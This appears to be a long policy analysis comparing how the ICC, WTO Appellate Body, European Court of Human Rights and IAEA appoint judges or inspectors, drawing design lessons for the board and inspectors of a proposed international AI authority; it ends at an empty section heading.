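An AI authority that kept government nominations would have to decide what happens after a negative opinion. In Luxembourg, appointments must be unanimous, so the opinion is final in practice. The same rule would be dangerous for an AI board, because any state could block a well-qualified nominee, and a state that opposed oversight could keep the board empty. If states elected members by simple majority, a powerful government might collect enough votes to override the experts. This is a real risk, because powerful states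 with populist governments have been especially likely to send under-qualified people to senior UN posts.

A rule between these two would let a negative opinion stand unless two-thirds of the member states voted to override it. States could then correct a panel that was plainly wrong, but a government could not save a weak nominee with the support of only a few allies. Governments would also try harder to fill the panel with sympathetic experts, because its opinions would be harder to override. Governments should therefore have less say in choosing the panel's members as its opinions become more binding.

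## The International Criminal Court: regional minimums and an advisory committee

The International Criminal Court (ICC) tries individuals for genocide, war crimes, crimes against humanity and aggression. It has 18 judges, who serve nine years and cannot stand again. Every three years its member states, 125 of them in 2026, elect six judges. Like the European courts, the ICC has experts who assess nominees, but their advice is not binding. More unusually, a state's ballot counts only if it spreads its votes across regions, sexes and types of expertise.

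### Two lists of lawyers

Article 36 of the Rome Statute, the Court's founding treaty, requires all judges to have high moral character, impartiality and integrity, to qualify for the highest judicial office in their own country, and to be fluent in English or French. Each candidate must also fit one of two lists. List A is for people with established competence in criminal law and experience of criminal proceedings, for example as a judge, prosecutor or advocate. List B is for people with competence in areas of international law such as human rights, and long experience of legal work relevant to the Court. The bench should have at least nine judges from List A and five from List B, which leaves four seats open to either list.

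The treaty therefore requires a mix of skills as well as a mix of countries, unlike the rules for the International Court of Justice. An AI authority could use similar lists, one for people who evaluate models and one for people who have worked in safety engineering. One weakness is that the nominating government chooses the list, so it can enter a candidate with some experience in both fields on the list with fewer rivals.

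No two judges may be nationals of the same state. In choosing judges, states must also take into account the world's principal legal systems, geography and a fair representation of women and men. This requirement is about as vague as the UN Charter's "due regard" to geography. In resolution ICC-ASP/3/Res.6, the member states, meeting as the Assembly of States Parties, made it precise for regions and sexes, but not for legal systems.

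Each member may nominate one candidate, who must be a national of a member state, according to the Coalition for the ICC's *ICC judicial elections 2026*. This excludes Americans, Chinese and Russians, whose countries are not members. The United States and Russia have also imposed sanctions on people at the Court, including, as Laucci (2026) notes, a staff member who was standing for election as a judge.

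### The minimums as an algorithm

A minimum voting requirement is a rule that a ballot is valid only if it includes a set number of candidates from given groups. Each state has as many votes as there are seats to fill. A winner needs two-thirds of the states present and voting, and if too many candidates reach that mark, those with the most votes win. The Assembly of States Parties' *Procedure for the nomination and election of judges* sets out the steps, which its president repeats before every ballot:

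1. Count the judges from each group who are staying on the bench or have won a seat in an earlier ballot.
2. Subtract that count from the group's target. The targets are nine for List A, five for List B, six for each sex, and two for each region, or three if the region has more than 16 member states.
3. Reduce a region's minimum if it has too few candidates. If there are fewer than twice as many candidates as the minimum, it falls to half the number of candidates, rounded up. A region with one candidate has no minimum. A similar scale applies to each sex, so that with four women standing, for example, a state need not vote for more than two.
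4. Reject every ballot paper that misses any of the minimums. A state that has met them all may leave its other votes unused.
5. Drop the minimums for regions and sexes after four ballots, or earlier if no ballot paper could satisfy them all together. Keep those for the two lists until the bench has enough judges from each.

Once the minimum voting requirements no longer apply, the candidate with the fewest votes is eliminated before each new ballot, as long as at least two candidates remain for every seat.

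All five regions now have the higher target. In Radio Generation's *Lady Justice Aluoch (Rtd) details global voting map* (2026), Joyce Aluoch, a former ICC judge, put the number of member states at 33 in Africa, 28 in Latin America and the Caribbean, 25 in the Western group, 20 in Eastern Europe and 19 in Asia-Pacific.

If states are still deadlocked after four ballots, the regional minimums lapse, but the requirement for a mix of legal expertise remains. An AI authority would have good reason to copy this, since its board would be worse off without anyone who can evaluate a model than without a member from Eastern Europe.

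The rule would work less well on a small board. If three of nine seats fell vacant, each state would have only three votes, which might be too few to meet several minimums. Under the ICC's rule, all the regional and gender requirements would then lapse.

### One ballot for six seats

States voted on 30 November 2026 to fill six seats from 11 candidates. The Coalition for the ICC, a network of civil society groups, published the minimums beforehand. The table shows how they applied to the first ballot. The number of judges staying on the court is inferred from those minimums and the make-up of the new bench.

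| Group | Target | Judges staying | Shortfall | Candidates | Minimum |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| List A | 9 | 7 | 2 | does not affect the minimum | 2 |
| List B | 5 | 5 | 0 | does not affect the minimum | 0 |
| Africa | 3 | 2 | 1 | 6 | 1 |
| Asia-Pacific | 3 | 2 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Eastern Europe | 3 | 3 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Latin America and the Caribbean | 3 | 3 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Western Europe and Others | 3 | 2 | 1 | 3 | 1 |
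| Women | 6 | 6 | 0 | 6 | 0 |
| Men | 6 | 6 | 0 | 5 | 0 |

A state could vote for just two candidates, one African and one Western, if both were on List A. A ballot for only the Danish, Spanish, Swiss, Japanese and Ukrainian candidates would have been void because it included no African.

The Coalition's guide lists a minimum of one for Asia-Pacific too, but only Japan had nominated anyone from the region, so under the resolution that minimum should no longer have applied. The Assembly had extended the nomination period three times to attract a second candidate, but none came forward.

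Japan's Yoshimitsu Yamauchi won in the first round anyway, along with Mette Lyster Knudsen of Denmark, Guénaël Mettraux of Switzerland, Ana Peyró Llopis of Spain and Veronic Wright of The Gambia. Japan has had a judge at the Court continuously since it joined in 2007, according to Jiji Press's *Japan's Yamauchi Chosen as New ICC Judge to Succeed Akane* (2026). This suggests that a strong candidate from a well-connected country may not need a regional minimum.

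Five African candidates were left to compete for the sixth seat. Kenyan Digest's *Supreme Court Judge Njoki Ndung’u Leads ICC Election but Needs Further Votes* (2026) reported that Kenya's Njoki Ndung'u led the second round with 54 votes but needed 70. She won in the fourth round with 82 votes, according to The Standard's *Njoki Ndung'u elected ICC judge after four rounds of voting* (2026).

From March 2027 the bench will have eight judges from Europe, four from Africa and three each from Asia-Pacific and Latin America and the Caribbean, according to the Turkish report *UCM'de 18 yargıcın 6'sı yenilendi, Gambiya ilk kez yargıçla temsil edilecek*. Five of the eight Europeans belong to the Western group, which has 20% of the member states and will have 28% of the judges. Africa has 26% of the states and will have 22% of the judges. Every region reaches its target of three, but the minimums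 do not make the seats above that target proportional to each region's share of member states.

Money may explain part of the difference. Justice in Conflict's *The Politics of Electing ICC Judges* (2020) argues that candidates from poorer countries have little chance to become known because their governments cannot afford much campaigning in New York and The Hague. Aluoch, who stood in 2009, recalled embassies sitting with their candidates and said that voters look at the country as well as the person. But six African candidates were also competing with one another in 2026, while the Western group had only three candidates, all of whom won.

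### Required votes are not seats

A regional minimum makes every state vote for someone from a region, but states can choose different candidates. In 2026, each state had to vote for at least one of the six African candidates. If every state had voted for exactly one, and the votes had been spread evenly, each candidate would have appeared on about 17% of the ballots, far below the two-thirds needed for election.

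In 2023 the rule had much more force. Asia-Pacific had only one judge staying on, Japan's Tomoko Akane, and three candidates, so the minimum was two. Because every ballot had to name at least two of the three, their average share was at least two-thirds, and at least one had to reach the two-thirds needed to win. The rule in effect guaranteed the region a seat, through an accident of rounding. With four candidates, the guaranteed average would have been only half.

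The official results in the Assembly of States Parties' *Elected judges* (2023) show that nearly every state voted for only the minimum number of Asia-Pacific candidates. The three candidates received 229 votes on 114 valid ballots. Each ballot had to name at least two of them, so 113 states must have named exactly two and one named all three. Mongolia's Erdenebalsuren Damdin won a seat with 81 votes. Samoa's Clarence Nelson received 73, three short of the required majority.

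Damdin's election reduced the minimum to one, and Nelson's vote fell to 58. By the fifth round the minimum had lapsed, and he received 43 of 123 votes. He never won a seat. Candidates who seem likely to lose tend to lose votes in any election, so the rule was probably not the only cause of his decline. But the rule does seem to have brought him within three votes of a nine-year term, with votes from states that did not particularly want him.

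States also lost votes by filling in their ballots wrongly. Nine of the 123 ballots were invalid in the first round, six in the second, five in the third, one in the fourth and none in the fifth. A few more were invalid in later rounds, so not all the errors can be due to the minimums. South Korea's Keebong Paek missed election by one vote in the first round. He would have won if three of the nine invalid ballots had been valid and included his name. He missed by one vote twice more before winning in the eleventh round.

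States needed 22 rounds of voting in 2014, and Madaline George recounts that the last ten were between the candidates from Hungary and Timor-Leste alone. The two-thirds majority requirement is the main reason for such long contests, since the regional minimums stop applying after four ballots.

The gender minimum has a similar limit. By 2020 the bench had fallen to six women, exactly the target, and 12 men. Five of the women were staying, so each state had to vote for at least one woman. Nine of the 20 candidates were women, according to the GQUAL Campaign's *ICC States must vote for at least 4 women judges* (2020). States elected four, and the bench became evenly balanced. The rule required each state to cast only one vote for a woman, so it can't explain the whole increase. Mr Barriga, one of the rule's negotiators, nevertheless told a Parliamentarians for Global Action webinar that the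 minimums had worked well, and every region did reach its target in 2026.

### Guaranteed seats at the Law of the Sea Tribunal

The International Tribunal for the Law of the Sea in Hamburg, which settles disputes under the UN's 1982 treaty on the oceans, has a simpler rule. Its statute reserves at least three of the 21 seats for each of the UN's five regional groups, which fixes the region of 15 judges before anyone votes. Judges must have recognised competence in the law of the sea, and candidates need a two-thirds majority to be elected.

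The difference matters most when a region has few strong candidates. In 2020 the only Asia-Pacific nominee for the ICC was Khosbayar Chagdaa, a supreme court judge from Mongolia. The advisory committee doubted that his spoken English met the treaty's standard and found that he did not know the Court's law in depth. Because the region had only one nominee, it had no minimum. International Justice Monitor's *ICC Judicial Elections Reform* (2021) called it regrettable that the region had lost its chance to secure a seat. States did not elect Chagdaa. Under a guarantee like the Hamburg tribunal's, they would have had to elect him, find another Asian candidate or leave the seat empty.

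When a region's nominees are weak, the ICC's method therefore sacrifices some balance, whereas guaranteeing the region seats would sacrifice some merit. A guarantee can also reduce competition, because a region with three guaranteed seats can agree on three names and leave the voters no choice. The ICC gives regions a reason to nominate more people, since a single nominee gets no protection. But a region can avoid real competition by adding a weak second candidate to restore the minimum, much as a government in the Strasbourg system might list its favourite beside two worse people.

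An AI authority could guarantee a region its seat only if the screening panel has approved at least two of the region's nominees. Otherwise, the seat would be open to candidates from any region until the next election. A region could not secure a seat by padding its list with unqualified nominees, and a region with one excellent candidate could still compete.

### An advisory committee that passed everyone

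The Rome Statute allows the Assembly to set up an advisory committee on nominations, and the Assembly did so in 2011. The Advisory Committee on Nominations of Judges has nine members, who serve three-year terms and can normally be re-elected once.

In its early years the committee rejected almost no candidates. In 2017 all 12 passed, six as "particularly well qualified" and six as formally qualified, according to the Coalition for the ICC's *ASP Committee*. The two grades gave voters some information, but a government whose nominee got the lower grade could still say that the experts had approved its choice.

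In 2019, states widened the committee's mandate, requiring it to question candidates about their experience, ask for evidence of their legal knowledge, check references and give detailed reasons for its assessments. Candidates also had to sign a declaration about any allegations of misconduct against them. Governments could ask the committee for a confidential opinion on someone before nominating them, but none did in 2020.

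The Independent Expert Review, a study of the whole Court, appeared on 30 September 2020, the same date as the committee's first report under the new mandate, so it cannot have caused those changes. Elections were outside the experts' mandate, but they thought the problem serious enough to discuss anyway, according to International Justice Monitor's *IER Blog Series* (2021). Human Rights Watch's *Elect the Best in Upcoming ICC Judicial Elections* (2023) notes that the experts also confirmed that states had traded votes.

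In the 2020 public discussions, member states asked every candidate some of the same questions, and after the first day some nominees seemed to read out prepared answers, according to Human Rights Watch's *Ensuring High-Quality International Criminal Court Judges* (2020). By 2023, candidates faced individual questions based on the committee's assessment and could take written tests in English and French. In December 2023, the Assembly made the vetting of candidates permanent.

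The committee's membership is less regionally balanced than the bench. The Assembly of States Parties' *Advisory Committee on nominations of judges of the International Criminal Court* lists three current members from the Western group, two each from Eastern Europe and Latin America, and one each from Africa and Asia-Pacific. More than half the candidates in 2026 were African, so the only African member would have had to explain many candidates' national careers to the other eight.

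### Grades and votes

The Assembly of States Parties' *Report of the Advisory Committee on Nominations of Judges* (2020) introduced four grades. A "highly qualified" candidate would very likely make an important contribution to the Court, and a "qualified" one could contribute. "Only formally qualified" means the candidate meets the treaty's requirements but might not contribute much. "Not qualified" means the candidate does not meet them. With the third grade, the committee can warn states about a nominee without declaring them ineligible, and can do so much more clearly than under the old wording.

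Three committee members interviewed each of the 20 candidates by video for an hour, and the others could watch a recording. Members took no part in assessing candidates of their own nationality. The committee reached all its conclusions by consensus.

The committee graded Ishaq Bello, the chief judge of Nigeria's federal capital, "only formally qualified" because he knew little about the Court's procedures, despite his long experience of criminal trials. It could reasonably expect him to know more because he had written a master's dissertation on the Rome Statute, though the grade may seem harsh, since a good judge can learn new procedures. The committee also graded Laurence Massart, the president of Brussels' court of appeal, as highly qualified although she had never worked at an international court, so it did not simply reward insiders.

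States elected neither Bello nor Chagdaa, who had the same grade. They also did not elect two highly qualified candidates, Massart and Jasmina Ćosić Dedović, a war crimes judge from Bosnia and Herzegovina. Two other highly qualified candidates, Joanna Korner of Britain and Althea Alexis-Windsor of Trinidad and Tobago, won. Some highly qualified candidates had to lose because there were only six seats. These results fit a system in which a low grade hurts a candidate and a high one is not enough to win, but a few cases cannot show how much the grades influenced votes.

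Unlike the EU's panel, the committee publishes its reasons under each candidate's name, so outsiders can compare how it treated Bello and Massart and decide whether it was consistent.

In 2026 the committee wrote that it "could not make a conclusive determination" on the candidates' moral character. The Court's internal watchdog had collected allegations against candidates until 30 June and sent the committee a preliminary report on 11 July. The watchdog's final report was ready at the end of July, but by then the committee had finished its own, according to The Rio Times' *War Crimes Court Weighs Judges, Vetting Gap* (2026), which relies on an article by the legal commentator Carina Bury.

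The Coalition's timetable gave the committee until 17 August, so it might have been able to wait for the watchdog's findings. States could still have read those findings before voting, but without the committee's judgment of how serious they were. An AI authority could avoid this by requiring each candidate's character check to be finished before their name goes on the ballot.

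## Length and renewal of terms: the WTO Appellate Body and the European Court of Human Rights

The World Trade Organization (WTO) gave the members of its Appellate Body four-year terms, renewable once if no member state objected. In 2016 the United States objected to reappointing a South Korean member because of rulings he had joined, and since December 2019 the body has had too few members to hear a case. The European Court of Human Rights replaced its renewable six-year terms with a single nine-year term in 2010.

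### One objection is enough

A WTO panel rules first on a trade dispute, and either side can then appeal on points of law to the Appellate Body. The WTO's Dispute Settlement Understanding, the agreement that governs the process, gives the body seven members, three of whom hear each case. Each member must be a recognised expert in law and trade and "unaffiliated with any government", and the seven together must be broadly representative of the WTO's membership.

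WTO member states appoint Appellate Body members by consensus, so any one state can stop an appointment or a second term. A ruling, however, takes effect unless every state, including the winner, agrees to reject it. A government that dislikes the rulings therefore has little chance of stopping any one of them, but it can block the appointment or reappointment of the people who write them.

Seung Wha Chang's first term on the Appellate Body was due to end on 31 May 2016. On 23 May the United States told the other WTO members that it would oppose a second term, citing four rulings (Raja, 2016, *US stands alone in vetoing reappointment of Chang to AB*). It said that more than two-thirds of the analysis in a dispute between Panama and Argentina dealt with questions that did not need to be answered. It also objected to an abstract discussion in a case that it had won against India. In two cases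 about American duties on Chinese goods, it accused the Appellate Body of inventing an argument that neither side had made and of second-guessing American law. The United States denied that the outcomes had influenced it, and its objection to the ruling in the Indian case, which it had won, gives that denial some support.

South Korea replied that nobody could attribute a ruling to Chang, because each ruling is the decision of the Appellate Body as a whole and the agreement keeps individual opinions anonymous. It called the refusal an attempt to use reappointment "as a tool to rein in Appellate Body Members". *AB members challenge US over reappointment of Seung Wha Chang* (Kanth, 2016) reports that the six other members made a similar protest in a letter. The European Union wanted second terms to be more or less automatic. Japan did not object to Chang but pointed out that the agreement did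 not guarantee him a second term. It said the real dispute was over how much power the Appellate Body should have.

Japan was right about the text, since there would be little point in having two terms if states could never refuse the second. But a single state could refuse, whatever the others thought of Chang's work. Renewal normally gives a home government leverage over its own national. Kanth (2016), in *US body blow to DSU, creating systemic crisis*, recalls that the United States had earlier declined to support a second term for the American member Jennifer Hillman. Because renewal requires consensus, every government has the same leverage over every member.

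Brazil proposed a single term of six or seven years for Appellate Body members, with a regular meeting where states could comment on their work. Thirteen former members also recommended a single, longer term. The United States opposed the idea because states would lose their chance to remove a member who was doing the job badly, according to *United States Blocks Reappointment of WTO Appellate Body Member* (2016). This is a fair objection to single terms in general, but the WTO's member states can already correct a legal interpretation by a three-quarters vote, which requires a government to persuade others that the ruling was wrong.

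### From one seat to an empty bench

By February 2018 the United States was refusing to let the selection of new Appellate Body members begin (USTR, *U.S. Statement at the Meeting of the WTO Dispute Settlement Body*, 2018). As members' terms expired, the number left fell in December 2019 below the three needed to hear a case.

Some of the American complaints were sound. The agreement says that an appeal may "in no case" take more than 90 days. USTR's *Report on the Appellate Body of the World Trade Organization* (2020) calculates that appeals after a change of practice in 2011 took 133 days on average, excluding two very large aircraft disputes. But blocking appointments was an odd remedy for delay, because a body with no members cannot decide appeals at all. The report also objects more broadly that a democracy should not have to obey a rule imposed by "three individuals sitting in Geneva".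 Shorter appeals would not answer that objection, and a government could raise it against any AI authority with a safety veto.

A state that loses before a panel can now appeal "into the void", which keeps the ruling from becoming final. In September 2020 a panel found that American tariffs on Chinese goods broke WTO rules. The United States appealed and kept the tariffs, according to 도's *이러려고 7년을 막았나…美 반대로 전원공석인 WTO 상소기구, 슈퍼301조 발동시 제동장치 없어*. Mail & Guardian's *Dispute resolution, digital trade and small business form key focus for WTO* reported in September 2026 that the head of the WTO's legal division had counted 25 such appeals.

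All seven seats on the WTO Appellate Body are still empty. On 24 November 2026, Colombia asked on behalf of 132 members to start filling them. It was the group's 102nd attempt, and the United States refused again, according to the WTO's *Brazil requests dispute panel regarding additional duties imposed by the United States* (2026). Members are also discussing reforms, including ways to make panel rulings final. By March, 61 members had joined an interim arrangement for appeals, which had settled two appeals, according to the WTO's *DG cites MPIA as "practical, confidence-building bridge" pending dispute reform deal*. The arrangement binds only the members that join, so a government that prefers to have no working appeals body can stay out.

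Whether a government gains by blocking appointments until a body can no longer act depends on what happens without that body. At the WTO, the disputed tariff stays in place, which benefits the state that imposed it. An AI authority would have the same weakness if training runs could proceed unless it stopped them, because it could stop nothing without enough members. If runs instead needed its approval to start, a leading AI state that blocked appointments would halt its own developers, but a state with no frontier developers could halt everyone else's. No single state should therefore be able to block an appointment under either rule.

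### What changed in Strasbourg

Protocol 14, an amendment to the treaty that governs the European Court of Human Rights, changed the judges' terms of office. Voeten's earlier finding about judges with insecure careers could reflect either career pressure or the governments' choice of judges. Stiansen (2021), in *(Non)Renewable Terms and Judicial Independence in the European Court of Human Rights*, used the reform to separate these two explanations.

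Judges on the European Court of Human Rights sit on cases against their own states, so their votes in those cases can be compared with and without the prospect of another term. If they favoured their states only because governments pick like-minded judges, removing that prospect should make no difference. Stiansen found that removing it "significantly reduced judges' tendency to favor their nominating states", so some of the earlier favouritism was probably an effort to keep the job. The drop was not necessarily large, because a small change can also be statistically significant.

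*Judicial independence and impartiality* (Molbæk-Steensig and Quemy, 2023) examined what judges wrote instead of how they voted. After the change to single terms, judges wrote more separate opinions, and more of these criticised the judge's own state while fewer defended it. Judges on single terms were also more likely to treat a violation as part of a wider problem and to advise their own state on how to fix it. This suggests that they used their knowledge of their own country to help the court.

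Expert screening of nominees for the court also began in 2010, so later judges differed from earlier ones in how they were selected as well as in their terms. Judges who sat both before and after the change give the cleanest comparison, because the person and the appointing government stayed the same and only the prospect of another term was removed. Even so, two studies using different measures found effects in the same direction, which makes this some of the best evidence available on any appointment rule.

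A long single term is a particular problem in AI because members' expertise can become outdated. A member who began a nine-year term in December 2017 would be leaving only now, having learned the field before large language models became important. Brazil's six or seven years might suit an AI board better than nine, though it would make the board somewhat less stable.

### The judicial trilemma

*The Judicial Trilemma* (Dunoff and Pollack, 2017) draws on interviews with current and former judges to argue that an international court cannot maximise independence, accountability and transparency all at once. Independence means that judges can decide without fear of punishment or hope of reward. Accountability here means mainly that states can decide whether a judge stays in office, and transparency means that outsiders can see how each judge voted. If states can see the votes and control reappointment,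 they can punish a judge for a vote. A court can protect its judges by hiding the votes, which reduces transparency, or by ending reappointment, which reduces accountability.

| Court | Can a judge serve again? | Are individual votes public? | What the trilemma says the court gives up |
|---|---|---|---|
| International Court of Justice | Yes, after nine years | Yes | Independence |
| European Court of Human Rights before 2010 | Yes, after six years | Yes | Independence |
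| European Court of Human Rights since 2010 | No, one nine-year term | Yes | Accountability |
| EU Court of Justice | Yes, after six years | No | Transparency |
| WTO Appellate Body | Once, after four years | No | Transparency |

The Strasbourg reform supports the argument best, since the court ended reappointment, kept its votes public and seems to have become more independent. The International Court of Justice is less clear evidence. Its judges usually vote for their home states, but that finding includes ad hoc judges, who have no term to renew.

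Anonymity should have protected Chang, but the United States held him responsible for every ruling he had joined. When three people decide a case without dissent, anonymity hides little about what each of them thought.

Secrecy has also had limited success at the EU court, where *Shaping the Bench*, using data on all potential reappointments, finds that secret voting "fails to shield judges from ideological deselection". Most eligible judges were still reappointed, because governments also valued influence on the court, which they could see from whom colleagues chose for important posts. The study therefore disputes the belief that renewable terms weaken independence. This doesn't contradict Stiansen, who measured how judges vote when their own state is accused, while the EU study examines whom governments reappoint.

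National courts provide other exceptions. *Introduction to Symposium on Jeffrey L. Dunoff and Mark A. Pollack* recounts that a contributor to a 2017 debate on the trilemma pointed to Colombia and Venezuela, where rules meant to protect judges could fail against determined governments or criminals, and to Costa Rica and Argentina, where courts with strong accountability still won some independence. The trilemma is better read as a warning about combining public votes with renewable terms than as a universal law.

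Hillman (2017), in *Independence at the Top of the Triangle*, would put independence first. An AI authority could do that by giving its members single, non-renewable terms. It could still answer to states by publishing the reasons for its decisions, holding the regular meeting that Brazil proposed, and letting an outside tribunal remove a member for misconduct but not for an unpopular vote.

### The job after the term

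Members who serve a single term don't have to seek reappointment, but they still have to think about their next job. Stiansen's conference paper *Institutional Reform and Judicial Behaviour in the European Court of Human Rights* points out that governments may reward a loyal judge in other ways, such as with a different appointment. A member who joins an AI board at 40 for nine years will leave at 49 and need work for another fifteen years or more.

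If members receive a pension as soon as their term ends, they no longer need another job for the money, but they may still want an important post. A cooling-off period addresses this more directly by barring former members from certain jobs for a few years. It should cover jobs at AI developers and posts that governments can hand out, such as ambassador or head of a national AI institute. A ban on all public employment would go too far, because it would keep many academics from returning to their universities.

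The authority should pay former members during the cooling-off period, or it will mostly attract the rich and the nearly retired. If one member of a nine-member board leaves each year and waits three years on full salary, the authority pays twelve people instead of nine. This is cheap for a body that could halt a project worth billions. A government or company can still promise a member a job and deliver it after the cooling-off period. Keeping individual votes confidential until that period ends would make it harder to check that the member had voted as promised.

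### How long a majority takes to win

With staggered terms, only part of a board is replaced at a time. Suppose all terms last nine years, nobody leaves early, and a coalition of states starts with no friendly members and then wins every vacancy. For a majority, it needs eight seats on a board of 15 and five on a board of nine.

| Board | What the coalition must win | Shortest wait | Longest wait |
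|---|---|---|---|
| 15 seats, five filled every three years | 2 elections | 3 years | 6 years |
| 9 seats, one filled each year | 5 vacancies | 4 years | 5 years |
| 9 seats, all filled together | 1 election | almost none | 9 years |

The wait depends on when the coalition forms. On the 15-seat board, a coalition that forms just before an election wins five seats at once and has ten three years later, while one that forms just after an election waits six years to get ten.

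If a coalition is equally likely to form at any time, the average wait for a takeover is four and a half years in all three cases, so staggering does not lengthen it. Staggering does prevent a coalition from taking the whole board within weeks of forming, as it could if every term ended that month. It also leaves some experienced members in place to question the new ones when a majority changes hands.

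Shorter terms reduce the protection. If nine members served six years each and three seats came up every two years, a coalition would need two to four years to gain a majority. A coalition would also rarely start with no friendly members. If it already had two with years left to serve, it would need only three more vacancies on the board that fills one seat a year, which would take two to three years.

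A new board has to stagger its members' first terms. The WTO did this by drawing lots to give three of its first seven members two-year terms. A nine-member AI board could draw lots for first terms of four to twelve years, which would produce one vacancy a year from the fourth year on. Terms of one to nine years would leave one member with only a year, hardly enough to learn the work. If a member leaves early, the replacement should serve only the rest of the term, as at the WTO, so that vacancies don't bunch together.

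### Empty seats and the holdover rule

Staggered terms protect a board against a coalition that wins appointments, but not against a state that blocks them. If a nine-member board needs five members present to decide, a state that blocks every appointment can shut it down in four to five years, when the fifth seat falls vacant. A coalition would need about as long to capture the board, but it would also need enough votes to win every election, whereas under a consensus rule one state can block appointments alone.

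A holdover rule keeps a member in office until a successor arrives. The Appellate Body wrote itself a weaker version, Rule 15, which let departing members finish appeals already assigned to them. It used the rule to keep Chang on his pending cases after the United States refused him a second term. India had objected in 1996 that only the member states could extend a term. The American report made the same objection and contrasted the rule with that of the International Court of Justice, whose transition rule is in its Statute. Rule 15 could not have kept the Appellate Body running, because departing members could not take new cases. An AI authority would need a full holdover rule in its treaty.

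Under the rule, a state that likes a departing member can block every successor to keep that member in office. The member, whom states could now replace at any time, has a reason to keep that state happy. A rule for one public body in the State of Maine limits part of this problem. Members there stay until a successor is named, but the successor's term runs from the date the previous term expired, so delay shortens the successor's term without shifting the timetable.

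The treaty should also limit the holdover, perhaps to one year. If states still had not agreed by then, the screening panel could fill the seat from nominees it had already approved. A government would then gain little by blocking a candidate, since it would lose its say in the appointment.

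## Inspectors a state can refuse, and rules that exclude a state's nationals

A government that cannot block an appointment may still be able to keep the person out of the country. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which checks that states do not divert nuclear material from peaceful uses to weapons, can only send a state inspectors whom that state has individually accepted. In September 2023 Iran used this rule to remove about a third of the IAEA's most experienced inspectors there. Other international bodies keep a state's own nationals out of cases that concern it. Either rule would limit the expertise available to an AI authority, because so many of the people who understand frontier models come from the states it would oversee, or work in them.

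### How a state accepts an inspector

A state accepts or refuses each named inspector through a procedure called designation, set out in the IAEA's model agreement (copy hosted by the Federation of American Scientists). The agency's director general sends the state each proposed inspector's name, qualifications, nationality and grade, and the state has 30 days to reply. The director general may designate only people the state has accepted, so a state can delay an inspector's designation by not answering.

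Iran's agreement, reprinted in the IAEA's *The Text of the Agreement Between Iran and the Agency* (1974), lets Iran object to an inspector when the agency proposes them or at any time afterwards. Iran doesn't have to give a reason, and if it objects, the agency must propose someone else. If repeated refusals would impede inspections, the director general can refer the matter to the Board of Governors, the 35 states that supervise the agency, for "appropriate action". Iran also has a general duty to make sure inspectors can work effectively.

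The agreement does not specify how many refusals are too many, or how skilled a replacement must be. A state can keep out the agency's best inspectors while accepting every substitute and allowing every scheduled visit.

In 1997 the Board approved a stronger model, the Additional Protocol (reprinted in James Martin Center for Nonproliferation Studies, 2026), after discovering how much of its nuclear programme Iraq had hidden. An inspector now counts as designated unless the state objects within three months. This is longer than the older model's 30 days, but the agency no longer needs a reply. The state must also issue a multiple-entry visa, valid for at least a year, within a month of a request. The older model only asks for visas "as quickly as possible".

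The U.S. State Department's *U.S.-IAEA Safeguards Agreement* (2002) calls these procedures an improvement but adds that the United States kept its right to withdraw its acceptance of an inspector later. The protocol therefore makes it easier for new inspectors to start work but does little to protect those already working. It was in force in 144 states at the end of 2025. Iran signed it in 2003 but never brought it into force, and ended its provisional application in February 2021, according to the IAEA (2025). Even if Iran had still been applying the protocol in 2023, it could probably have removed the same inspectors.

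### Iran removes the enrichment specialists

On 16 September 2023 Iran told the IAEA that it was withdrawing the designation of several inspectors, having removed another shortly before. Rafael Grossi, the agency's director general, wrote in *IAEA Director General's Statement on Verification in Iran* (2023) that the inspectors had "unique knowledge in enrichment technology" and had done essential work at Iran's enrichment plants. He condemned the decision as disproportionate and unprecedented, but acknowledged that Iran's safeguards agreement formally permitted it.

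Enrichment raises the share of the uranium isotope that can sustain a chain reaction, and highly enriched uranium can be used in a bomb. An inspector who has watched the same enrichment plant for years may notice a changed pipe connection that a capable newcomer would miss. Suppose inspectors' skill is spread evenly from 0 to 100. If a state removes a third of them at random, the average stays at 50. If it removes the best third, the average falls to 33. Both removals leave the same number of inspectors, so a rule that only requires enough inspectors to remain would treat them the same.

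Iran appears to have chosen which inspectors to bar by nationality. Dawn's *IAEA condemns Iran's barring of inspectors* (2023) cites a diplomat in Vienna who said Iran had removed all the French and German members of the team, which already had no Americans or Britons. Al-Monitor's *IAEA blasts Iran over latest inspector exclusion* (2023) reports that Iran's foreign ministry called the step retaliation for "political abuses" by the United States, France, Germany and Britain. Iran thus responded to a complaint about governments by removing international officials who may have done nothing wrong.

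The IAEA could still employ these inspectors in Vienna to study reports and samples from Iran, but it lost their judgment on site. Grossi called their exclusion a "very serious blow" in November, according to Reuters' *Iran's barring of inspectors is serious blow to IAEA's work, Grossi says* (2023), but nobody has published a way to measure how much harder it made detecting a violation.

The Board took no action at its meeting that month, according to the Arms Control Association's *IAEA Condemns Iran for Failure to Cooperate*. Almost nine months later, in a resolution of 5 June 2024, it called on Iran to restore the inspectors (IAEA, 2025). A developer could complete a large training run in that time, so an AI authority would need to settle a dispute over inspectors in days.

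### From fewer inspectors to none

Israel and the United States struck Iran's nuclear sites in June 2025. The IAEA withdrew all its inspectors for their safety by the end of that month, and on 2 July Iran enacted a law suspending cooperation, according to another IAEA report (2025). Grossi and Iran's foreign minister agreed on inspection procedures in Cairo in September, but inspectors did not get back into the bombed sites. A second war began on 28 February 2026.

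The Board referred Iran to the UN Security Council in September 2026, the first referral in 20 years, according to Hürriyet Daily News' *UN nuclear watchdog urges Iran to take ‘steps’ towards inspections*. That month inspectors visited only the Bushehr power plant. The agency still cannot account for 440.9 kg of uranium enriched to 60%, enough for up to ten weapons if Iran enriched it further. On 15 November a deputy foreign minister, Kazem Gharibabadi, refused access to the damaged sites until Iran's conditions were met and the war was definitively over. La Nouvelle Tribune's *Nucléaire : Téhéran refuse l'accès à ses sites touchés à l'AIEA* (2026) reported that he suspected the agency wanted to find out how well American weapons had worked.

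War and the loss of all access explain the missing uranium much better than the withdrawals of 2023 do, since the French and German specialists could not have visited the bombed sites either. But people running an AI data centre would recognise Gharibabadi's suspicion. An inspector who checks how a laboratory secures its models also learns where that security is weak, which a rival government would like to know.

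The Chemical Weapons Convention has a better rule on when a state may refuse inspectors. A state may reject them in advance, but once it has received notice of an inspection, it may not remove a designated inspector from that team. An AI authority could add a limit on how many specialists a state may refuse without giving reasons, perhaps two a year. It could also bar a training run from starting until the host state has accepted a team with every skill the inspection needs. A state that rejected all the good evaluators would then delay its own developers.

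### Board seats for technically advanced states

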